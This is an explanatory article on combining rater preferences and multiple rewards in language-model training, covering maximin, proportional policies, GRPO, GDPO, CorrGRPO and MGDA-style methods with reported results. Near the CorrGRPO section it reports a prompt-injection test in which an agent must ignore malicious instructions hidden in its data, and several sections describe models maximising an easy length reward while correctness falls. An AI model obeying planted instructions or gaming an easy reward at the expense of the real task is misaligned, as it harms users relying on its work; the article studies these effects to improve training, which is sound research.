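A sum of utilities takes into account how much each rater cares, but comparisons record this poorly. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from a new answer and 30% lose a larger amount. If that amount is 5, the new answer changes average utility by 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. But the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time, so it wins 51.4% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the loss doubles to 10, the average change falls to −2.3, but the new answer still wins 51.2% of comparisons because the second group was already choosing the old answer almost every time.

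The paper shows that a pooled reward is a weighted average of the raters' utilities, under an assumption about how the compared answers vary. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across comparisons, where p is the chance that the rater picks the first answer. On a single comparison, a rater who is 60% sure has a weight of 0.24, about five times the 0.0475 of a rater who is 95% sure.

The sign estimator is a correction that leaves the rest of training unchanged. It finds the reward that agrees with the most individual choices, instead of fitting the choice probabilities. The paper proves that this reward ranks answers by their true average utility if the raters' utilities are symmetric around the average. In that case, the answer with the higher average utility also wins more than half of the comparisons.

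Without symmetry, the correction can fail. In the example above, the new answer wins 51.4% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks it first, even though its average utility is lower. The paper cites a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons.

To test the method, the researchers chose 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one to the other. A standard pooled reward ranked the two responses differently from the true average preference in 11.6% of the pairs, and the sign estimator did so in 8.2%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, these figures rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. The sign estimator did better even though the simulated preferences weren't exactly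 symmetric.

The paper defends averaging utilities with Harsanyi's theorem, but acknowledges that its utilities describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. Averaging also requires a common unit of utility. The Bradley–Terry model provides one by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. A careless rater who often picks the answer they like less therefore appears to have weak preferences.

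Recovering the average also doesn't protect a minority whose total loss is smaller than everyone else's total gain. A supporter of the sum would accept that result, because the average includes the size of the minority's loss. To reject the sum, one has to object to how the gains and losses are distributed, which isn't necessary for rejecting pooling.

### Does taking the minimum help?

The maximin experiments replaced one pooled reward with a separate reward for each group and combined those rewards by taking the lowest, so the improvement could have come from the separate rewards alone. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) kept the groups' scores separate throughout and compared three ways of combining them.

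The language models had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters and answered survey questions. In one task, the model estimated what share of a group would choose each option. In the other, it ranked the options. One dataset covered people in different countries, and the other covered demographic groups in the United States. The model gave one answer to each question, and each group scored that answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the group's views. The groups shared only these scores, not their survey data.

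The first rule averages the groups' scores and the second takes the lowest. The third, APPA, keeps a running record h of how well the model has served each group and gives the group a weight proportional to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

If two groups' records are 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. The method then combines the weighted scores with a formula that behaves roughly like a weighted sum, but switches to the plain average when the groups' scores are almost equal. The weights therefore shift towards whichever group is behind, while every group always has some influence.

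The table gives the final score of the worst-off group in eleven comparisons.

| Task | Model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares | Gemma | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, shares | Gemma | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
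| | Llama | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The minimum rule left the worst-off group with a lower score than APPA did in nine of the eleven comparisons, and a lower score than the plain average did in three. It beat APPA for Llama and Qwen on the ranking of US groups. In a twelfth comparison, with Qwen on the shares of US groups, the minimum rule also had a higher average across groups than APPA, 0.823 to 0.780. Several of the differences are tiny, and the results have no error margins.

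Srewa and colleagues suggest that maximising the minimum didn't produce the highest minimum because learning can stall when each update uses only one group's scores and discards the rest. The rule may also have had a slightly different target from the one reported, since its formula takes the lowest score on each question, while the table compares the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for group A and 0.5 for group B on one question, and the reverse on the next, so each group averages 0.7. A model that scores 0.6 for both groups on both questions has a higher minimum on each question (0.6 instead of 0.5) but a lower average for each group (0.6 instead of 0.7). These results are therefore evidence against one way of training with maximin, but only weak evidence against maximin as a goal.

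The scores also depend on predictions, because Srewa and colleagues train and evaluate the language models using a separate model's estimates of each group's views, which are based on a few of that group's survey answers. Matching survey answers is also a narrower task than writing answers that different groups like.

A Nash-type rule is another way to favour groups that are behind without ignoring the others. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, train a model that adapts its style to the user. They noticed that such models can give some groups less accurate answers to factual questions. If Rᵢ is the total reward for group i, which includes accuracy and the preferred style, their objective is the average over groups of

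Rᵢ + λ log(Rᵢ + c)

where λ sets the strength of the logarithm and c is a small constant. With λ = 1, a small gain counts about 3 times its size for a group at 0.5 and 2.25 times for a group at 0.8. The rule is milder than Nash welfare because it also includes the plain sum. A separate penalty applies when a group's accuracy differs from the average.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it with and without the logarithm. StereoSet tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge.

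| Test | Version | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Without logarithm | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| | With logarithm | 0.788 | 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro | Without logarithm | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| | With logarithm | 0.805 | 0.800 |

The logarithm raised both the average and the lowest score. This would be more surprising for the preferences of a majority and a minority. The correct answer to a factual question is the same for everyone, so helping one group need not harm another. The users were also simulated. When the prompts for MMLU-Pro stated the style the user wanted, the full method's worst-group accuracy was only 0.757.

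### Who counts as the worst-off group

Maximin depends on where zero falls on each group's reward scale, which preference comparisons don't determine. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change the predictions but can change which group maximin helps. One solution is to measure each group's gain over the starting model, because the constant then cancels out.

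Measuring gains creates a different problem if one group's raters are careless. Suppose their choices are almost random, so their fitted rewards never differ by more than 0.1, while the other group's rewards differ by up to 3. The careless group's gain can't exceed 0.1, so it will usually look worse off. Maximin would then give up almost all of the other group's possible gain of 3 to raise the careless group's gain from 0.05 to 0.1. The careless group would barely affect the sum.

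A group with extreme views can have a similar effect. Suppose a neutral answer is worth 8 to the majority and 6 to the minority, and a partisan answer is worth 5 to the majority and 7 to the minority. Maximin selects the neutral answer. If the minority exaggerates and reports 2 for the neutral answer and 4 for the partisan one, maximin selects the partisan answer. The sum still selects the neutral answer, by 10 to 9, although a larger exaggeration would change that too. If the low scores are sincere, a supporter of maximin would say the rule is working as intended, but the developer usually can't tell whether they are.

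The choice also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose four equally large groups of users give two styles of answer these scores:

| Users | Style 1 | Style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 8 | 7 |
| Young men | 8 | 3 |
| Older women | 4 | 7 |
| Older men | 4 | 3 |

If the developer compares women with men, style 1 gives each group an average of 6, while style 2 gives women 7 and men 3, so maximin selects style 1. If she compares younger with older users, style 1 gives them averages of 8 and 4, while style 2 gives both 5, so maximin selects style 2. If she compares all four groups, maximin selects style 1 again. The average over all users is 6 for style 1 and 5 for style 2, however she divides them.

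Clustering raters by their choices avoids picking a demographic category, but someone still has to decide how many clusters to use. *The Sign Estimator* tested the clustering method from Chakraborty and colleagues as a way to recover the average preference. Two clusters worked better than a single pooled reward, but three or five did worse than two. The paper suggests that with more clusters, each has too little data, or the algorithm settles on the wrong groups. A very small minority may have too few raters to form a cluster.

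Harsanyi's objection that maximin doesn't account for how many people lose also applies to groups of users. Maximin ranks scores of 5 for the majority and 4 for the minority above scores of 8 and 3, even if the majority makes up 99% of users.

A developer has a reason to ignore the groups' sizes when their shares of the data are arbitrary. If a company hired ten times as many raters from one country as from another, the ratio is weak evidence of who will use the model or how much each person's interests matter. But a developer who knows the true shares can correct the weights directly. Maximin is easier to justify when a group's low score reflects serious harm than when it reflects taste.

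### Answering in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose letting the size of a group determine how often the model gives that group's favourite answer. They start with a prompt that has two possible answers, where slightly more than half of the raters prefer the first. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF makes the model give the first answer every time. If a few raters change their preference to the second answer, the model gives that one every time instead.

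The penalty weakens this effect. Suppose 51% of raters prefer the first answer, so its reward is 0.04 higher than the second's, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β = 0.01, the trained model gives the first answer 98% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 60% of the time, and with β = 1 it does so exactly 51% of the time. But developers normally choose β for other reasons, so they rarely get a proportional result.

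A simple way to be proportional is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite answer. This is impossible if the data contain only pooled comparisons, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparison results. But the comparisons do limit how many raters can favour each answer. If an answer loses to another 80% of the time, at most 20% of raters can rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues use such limits to find every combination of group sizes that fits the data, then choose a policy close to the set of these combinations.

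Their method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, because it defines a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. It guarantees that each answer's probability is at least some fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. It also limits what a group can achieve by misreporting its preferences, so no group can make its favourite the only answer unless it is the whole population. Maximin has no such limit, as the example of the neutral and partisan answers shows.

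A proportional policy can be worse for everyone than a compromise. Suppose half of the raters value answer A at 1, B at 0 and a compromise at 0.9, while the other half value B at 1, A at 0 and the compromise at 0.9. A proportional policy gives A and B equally often and never gives the compromise, because nobody ranks it first. Each group gets 0.5 on average. The sum, maximin and Nash welfare would all select the compromise, which gives everyone 0.9. Kim, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of proportionality considers only each group's first choice.

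## Training a language model on correctness, format and length at once

A single answer can often be correct, short and well formatted, whereas different groups of users may want different answers to the same prompt. When one answer can satisfy all three objectives, it has the highest possible weighted sum, so maximising that sum neglects none of them. Training can still neglect one, because the learning algorithm makes many small changes to the model, each based on a few sampled answers rather than all possible ones. These changes can favour whichever objective is easiest to improve.

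Programs, rather than human raters, usually compute these rewards. One program compares the final answer with a known solution, another checks the layout, and a third counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer.

### How GRPO compares answers

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that GRPO saves memory by replacing the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same question. With several rewards, an update usually works as follows:

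1. The language model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's weighted rewards.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
4. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

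The result of step 3 is the answer's training signal, or "advantage". Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, show that the division in this step can erase differences between rewards. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights, and only two answers. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.4142, so the signals are

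(0 − 1) / 1.4142 = −0.7071 and (2 − 1) / 1.4142 = 0.7071

If the second answer earns only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. The average is then 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.7071, so the signals are again −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same signals. The update therefore reinforces the better answer equally strongly whether it is better on one objective or on both.

### Normalising each reward separately

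Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. When the totals are 0 and 2, the answers differ on both rewards. Each reward contributes −0.7071 to the first answer and 0.7071 to the second, so the signals are −1.4142 and 1.4142. When the totals are 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, the answers tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, so the signals are −0.7071 and 0.7071.

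If the rewards are weighted, GDPO applies the weights after normalising the rewards. It then rescales the signals across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Some differences between answers still disappear under GDPO. Suppose the first two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues claim it does. The first reward's normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second's are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so they cancel for every answer.

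Separate normalisation also discards information about how far apart the scores are. Suppose a correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward from 0 to 1. One answer scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and another scores −3 and 1. Their totals are 3 and −2, so GRPO favours the first. Under GDPO with equal weights, they tie. The tie is reasonable if the correctness reward's wider range was an accident, but not if the developer chose it because correctness matters more.

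### Tool calling, mathematics and coding

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to call external tools such as search functions, using the correctness and format rewards just described. The table gives average results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
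|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The third row is the clearest case of neglect. Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format, even though totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give different signals. A plausible reason is that answers can differ by up to 6 points on correctness but by only 1 on format. When the answers to a question differ only in format, the division makes that 1-point difference count as much as a larger one would. Without the division, the correctness reward dominates.

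This result also weakens one argument for GDPO, which is that it can produce more distinct signals than the other methods Liu and colleagues compare. GRPO without the division can produce more distinct signals than ordinary GRPO, but it did worse here.

In mathematics, an answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and another 1 if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 answers per question. The table shows results on AIME-24, a difficult competition for American school students. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit.

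| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both algorithms made all three models less accurate on this test, although correctness had the same weight as length. In the smallest model's training curves, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

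GDPO's advantage over GRPO was clearer on length than on correctness. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer answers over the length limit in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four.

The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and up to three rewards: the share of tests that a program passes, a length reward given only to fully correct programs, and a reward for running without errors. The table shows the results on CodeContests, one of four test sets.

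| Rewards | Algorithm | Tests passed | Over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 47.3% | 83.0% | 29.7% |
| Tests and length | GRPO | 63.2% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| | GDPO | 65.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| All three | GRPO | 65.6% | 19.3% | 3.9% |
| | GDPO | 65.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% |

Adding the third reward reduced errors far more than changing the algorithm did. With all three rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO on every test set, and it had fewer errors and fewer answers over the length limit.

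### When one reward is much easier than another

A developer who cares more about correctness than length might lower the weight on length. When Liu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1, length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. At 0.25, the share clearly rose under both methods. They write that a model often maximises a much easier reward regardless of the weights, but the result at 0.25 suggests that a large enough difference in weights has an effect.

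GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards, which helps explain why small changes in the weight have so little effect. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, and two of them are within the length limit. With a length weight of w, the totals are w, w, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both proportional to w, so w cancels out in the division. The two short answers get the same positive signal whether w is 1 or 0.01. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, and small changes in the weight had little effect there too.

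A conditional reward avoids the problem by paying for the easier objective only when the answer meets the harder one:

| Answer | Ordinary total | Total with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary total gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. The conditional reward gives the short wrong answer nothing, so a group of wrong answers doesn't train the model to be brief. The next table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with averages over the five mathematics tests in the last two columns.

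| Length reward | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Conditional | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that conditioning the reward protects correctness better than changing the weights. Under GDPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy above its level before training but also led to more long answers. Under GRPO, it led to more long answers without improving average accuracy. Once the reward was conditional, changing the weights had more predictable effects, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

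A conditional reward suits an objective that matters only when the answer is correct. It suits safety less well, because a wrong answer can still be dangerous. With a conditional reward, the model also learns little about the easier objective if it rarely meets the harder one.

Conditional rewards can also fail in long training runs. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and a brevity bonus given only for correct answers. The model started at 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer. After 1,200 steps, one run had fallen to 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens. A second run, with a different random start, had collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens.

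Every run that also applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, even when the term's weight was only 0.01. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, because length alone then determines the training signal. But their printed formula subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which would encourage longer answers. Either the formula contains a misprint or the explanation doesn't fit these runs. Their remedy reduces the brevity bonus whenever accuracy drops. On MATH-500, it cut token use by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the starting model's.

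### Weights that change during training

Two follow-ups to GDPO change the weights as training proceeds. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, object that both GRPO and GDPO keep listening to a reward after the model has learned it, when the remaining differences are mostly noise. In one of their examples, a nearly learned reward differs from its average by −0.05 on the first of four answers, 0.05 on the second and nothing on the others. Only the first answer earns anything on a second reward, which the model is just starting to learn. GDPO gives the two answers these signals:

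First answer: −1.41 + 1.73 = 0.32
Second answer: 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83

The second answer ranks higher because normalisation makes a difference of 0.05 in one reward count about as much as real progress on the other.

Stage-aware weighting (SAW) weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average). This coefficient is 0.33 for a yes-or-no reward that 90% of answers earn and 3 for one that 10% earn, so the second reward gets nine times the weight. If the four answers above were the whole batch, the new reward would get about 98% of the weight, and the first answer would rank higher.

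The gains in tool calling were small. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised overall accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 36.3% to 36.4% under GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% under GDPO. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO on the larger model, contrary to Liu and colleagues' result on an earlier version of the test. SAW also improved summaries of Reddit posts, but the same language model scored the summaries in training and in the final test. Each experiment used only two rewards.

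SAW's weights depend on where each reward's scale starts. If half the answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the reward's coefficient of variation is 1. Scoring the same answers 6 and 5 lowers it to 0.09. To avoid this, He et al. first subtract the lowest possible score, but they note that a learned reward model may have no known minimum.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue that variation is the wrong thing to measure. If every answer scores about 0.3 on some objective, the scores vary little, but there is plenty of room to improve. Their method, saturation-aware reweighting, normalises each reward as GDPO does and multiplies its weight by

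(1 − s)^γ

where s is the batch's average score on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the average is 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, and γ is 1. The factors are then 0.05 and 0.6. An answer with normalised scores of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness has a signal of 0.5 under GDPO, before the final rescaling, so training makes it more likely. With the new factors the signal is 0.075 − 0.6 = −0.525, so training makes it less likely.

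These factors are related to the welfare functions in earlier sections. If they multiplied the average scores directly, each update would be a gradient step towards minimising the sum of the shortfalls, 1 − s, each raised to the power γ + 1. At γ = 0 this is an ordinary sum, and as γ grows the rule approaches maximin. The normalisation makes the relationship only approximate, and Wang and colleagues used values of γ no higher than 1.

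They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correctness and length. Responses of up to 1,024 tokens got full marks for length, and those of 2,048 or more got none. The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests, with the standard deviation across two or three training runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME-24 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
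| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 25.6% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 28.3% | 856 |

The advantage over SAW is about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage over GDPO is larger, but the answers are also longer. With all three methods, the model lost at least nearly half of its original accuracy on AIME, so changing the weights reduced the neglect of difficult problems but did not remove it.

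A faulty reward can mislead this method, because it treats lower scores as room for improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting a random 30% of length rewards to zero. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with γ at 0.75, 2.3 with SAW and 5.9 with GDPO, but each figure comes from a single run.

### Correlation normalisation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, find a different fault in GRPO. The standard deviation of the total reward depends on how much each reward varies and on whether the rewards rise and fall together, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the third accounts for about 91% of the total's variance.

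CorrGRPO subtracts the average from the total as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the example, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and each has a correlation of 0.11 with the third. The divisor is

√(3 + 2 × (0.98 + 0.11 + 0.11)) = √5.4, or about 2.3

instead of GRPO's 3.9. Every answer in the group has the same divisor, so CorrGRPO never changes which answers the update favours within a group. It changes only how much each question counts relative to other questions. The third reward still dominates the totals themselves.

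CorrGRPO doesn't solve the problem in NVIDIA's example either. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the divisor is 1 and the signals are −0.5 and 0.5. For totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary together, so the divisor is √4 = 2 and the signals are again −0.5 and 0.5.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, CorrGRPO still had the highest average pass rate at all four sizes of coding model, each trained with seven rewards. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The first two columns refer to 228 test problems from the programming site LeetCode.

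| Training | Passes all tests | Runs without errors | Average pass rate, four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 80.7% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 15.8% | 85.5% | 47.3% |
| GDPO | 16.2% | 84.2% | 48.9% |
| CorrGRPO | 24.1% | 80.7% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO solved many more problems than the other methods, but unlike them it didn't increase the share of programs that run, even though programs earned a separate reward for running.

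In another experiment, an agent had to complete a user's task and ignore malicious instructions hidden in its data. A 3-billion-parameter model completed 66.9% of tasks under attack when trained with GRPO and 84.4% when trained with CorrGRPO, but the share of successful attacks rose from 0% to 1.5%. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off, but not those who require that no attack succeed.

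### No guaranteed minimum

GDPO, SAW, saturation-aware reweighting and CorrGRPO still add up weighted terms. In GDPO the weights multiply normalised rewards, SAW and saturation-aware reweighting adjust those weights for each batch, and CorrGRPO rescales the total. None of them sets a minimum level for any objective.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method. Suppose the model's answers always have the right format, so the format reward has a factor of 0 at γ = 1. If later only 90% have the right format, the factor rises to just 0.1, while a correctness reward averaging 0.4 still has a factor of 0.6. Training may let the format get worse as long as that helps correctness more. A developer who needs a minimum has to add it as a constraint. Other methods combine the objectives' gradients, the directions in which each would change the model, so that no objective worsens in a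 small enough step.

### What developers disclose

According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, with a combination of rewards for results that rules can check, penalties for length, and rewards for keeping to one language. They also report that DeepSeek removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. After the same change, the small tool-calling model produced no correctly formatted output, but the model and rewards were different, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may not have had that problem.

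Predicting which objective a model will neglect requires knowing the rewards, their weights and ranges, any conditions on them, and the point at which the algorithm normalises the scores. Hu and colleagues publish these details for their coding experiment. Passing every test has a weight of 0.60, similarity to the structure of a reference solution 0.30, running without errors 0.25, speed 0.20, and three basic checks 0.05 each. A program that runs but fails a test can earn up to 0.70 of the 1.50 available.

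## Training a language model on separate losses for each quality

Another way to protect an objective is to change how each training step combines the objectives' gradients. *MGDA-Decoupled* does this with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, with no separate reward model. Each update raises the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's, and a number called the loss falls as this ratio grows relative to its value in the starting model.

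The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Every answer has ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each quality, the researchers kept every pair of answers whose ratings differ, so the same answer can be better than another for helpfulness and worse for honesty. Each quality has its own set of pairs and its own loss.

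### A summed step can make one objective worse

Training lowers a loss by changing the model's parameters in small steps. The loss's gradient determines the direction in which a small step lowers it fastest, or the objective's improvement direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and two objectives have improvement directions of (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Adding them gives a step of (3, 1). The effect of a small step on an objective is proportional to the dot product of the step and the objective's improvement direction:

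First objective: 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12
Second objective: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2

The second objective gets worse even though both have the same weight. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the step is (5w − 1, 1 − w), and both objectives improve if w is between 1/5 and 1/3. But the gradients change during training, so weights that improve both objectives now may not do so a hundred steps later.

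The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses new weights at every step. It uses the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the improvement directions. In the example, the squared length is

(5w − 1)² + (1 − w)² = 26w² − 12w + 2

This is lowest at w = 3/13, where the step is (2/13, 10/13). Its dot product with each of the two improvement directions is 8/13, so both objectives improve equally.

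The improvements are equal because the weighted averages form a line segment between (4, 0) and (−1, 1), and the shortest vector meets that segment at a right angle. If the point nearest the origin is an end of the segment, the improvements can differ. For example, with directions of (4, 0) and (1, 1), the shortest vector is (1, 1), which improves the objectives by 4 and 2.

Among steps of a fixed length, a step along the shortest vector makes the smallest improvement in any objective as large as possible. MGDA therefore applies maximin to the improvements from a single step. In the example, an MGDA step of length 1 improves each objective by 0.78, for a total of 1.57. A summed step of the same length improves the first objective by 3.79 but worsens the second by 0.63, for a total of 3.16. The MGDA step thus avoids worsening the second objective but produces only about half the total improvement.

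The MGDA step also doesn't depend on how many objectives point the same way. If three more objectives had a direction of (4, 0), the summed step would be (15, 1), and the second objective would get worse by 14 instead of 2. The MGDA step would stay the same. This protects an outnumbered objective, but Harsanyi's objection that the number of losers should matter then applies.

### Where MGDA stops

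MGDA stops at a Pareto stationary point, where the shortest vector is zero and no small step improves every objective at once. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA to large neural networks. They note that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal.

The losses can also be very unequal at a stationary point. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the two losses are θ² and (θ − 1)². If training starts at θ = −1, both losses fall as θ rises to 0. The first loss is then 0 and the second is 1. Raising θ further would increase the first loss, so MGDA stops. If training starts at θ = 2, MGDA stops at θ = 1, where the first loss is 1 and the second is 0.

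Minimising the equal-weight sum leads to θ = 0.5 from either starting point, with a loss of 0.25 on each objective. This is a fairer result than MGDA's, and maximin applied to the final losses would also be fairer. With small enough steps, MGDA guarantees only that no objective ends up worse than it began.

### Decoupling the coefficients from the gradients

MGDA also tends to give shorter gradients more weight. In the first example, the shorter gradient gets 10/13 of the weight. An objective that is almost finished has a gradient close to zero, so it can take nearly all the weight and stall the others. A variant called MGDA-Normalised first scales every gradient to the same length, but it then treats a nearly finished objective like one that has barely started.

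MGDA-Decoupled, the paper's own algorithm, divides each gradient by its loss, finds the coefficients that give the shortest weighted average of these scaled gradients, and applies those coefficients to the original gradients. An objective gets a larger coefficient if its loss is large compared with its gradient, which is a rough sign that the objective is still far from its best value.

The paper illustrates this with an artificial problem in which two objectives have the same best point but one has much steeper gradients. MGDA-Decoupled reached that point in 265 steps, MGDA-Normalised in 319 and the equal-weight sum in 1,201, while ordinary MGDA stalled. The equal-weight sum was slow here, but it did not neglect either objective.

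With decoupling, MGDA no longer guarantees that every objective improves. Suppose the objectives with directions (4, 0) and (−1, 1) have losses of 2 and 1. Dividing each direction by its loss gives (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and their shortest weighted average has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6. Applying these coefficients to the original directions gives a step of (1, 0.6), which improves the first objective by 4 and worsens the second by 0.4.

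This can also be an advantage. When two objectives conflict completely, MGDA stops, but the decoupled step still favours whichever has the higher loss. In the example with one parameter, it continues to θ = 0.5, where the losses are equal. So MGDA-Decoupled can act more like maximin on the losses, which is reasonable only if the losses are comparable. All DPO losses have the same formula, but inconsistent ratings can keep one quality's loss high no matter how long training lasts, and the algorithm would then keep favouring that quality.

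### Results on UltraFeedback

The experiments used two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it with 2.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with 0.5 billion. They compared MGDA-Decoupled and MGDA-Normalised with three simpler methods:

- Pooled ratings: add up each answer's four ratings, form pairs from the totals, and run ordinary DPO.
- Equal-weight sum: add up the four losses with fixed, equal weights.
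- Group-DRO: multiply each objective's weight by e^(0.1 × loss) at every step, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

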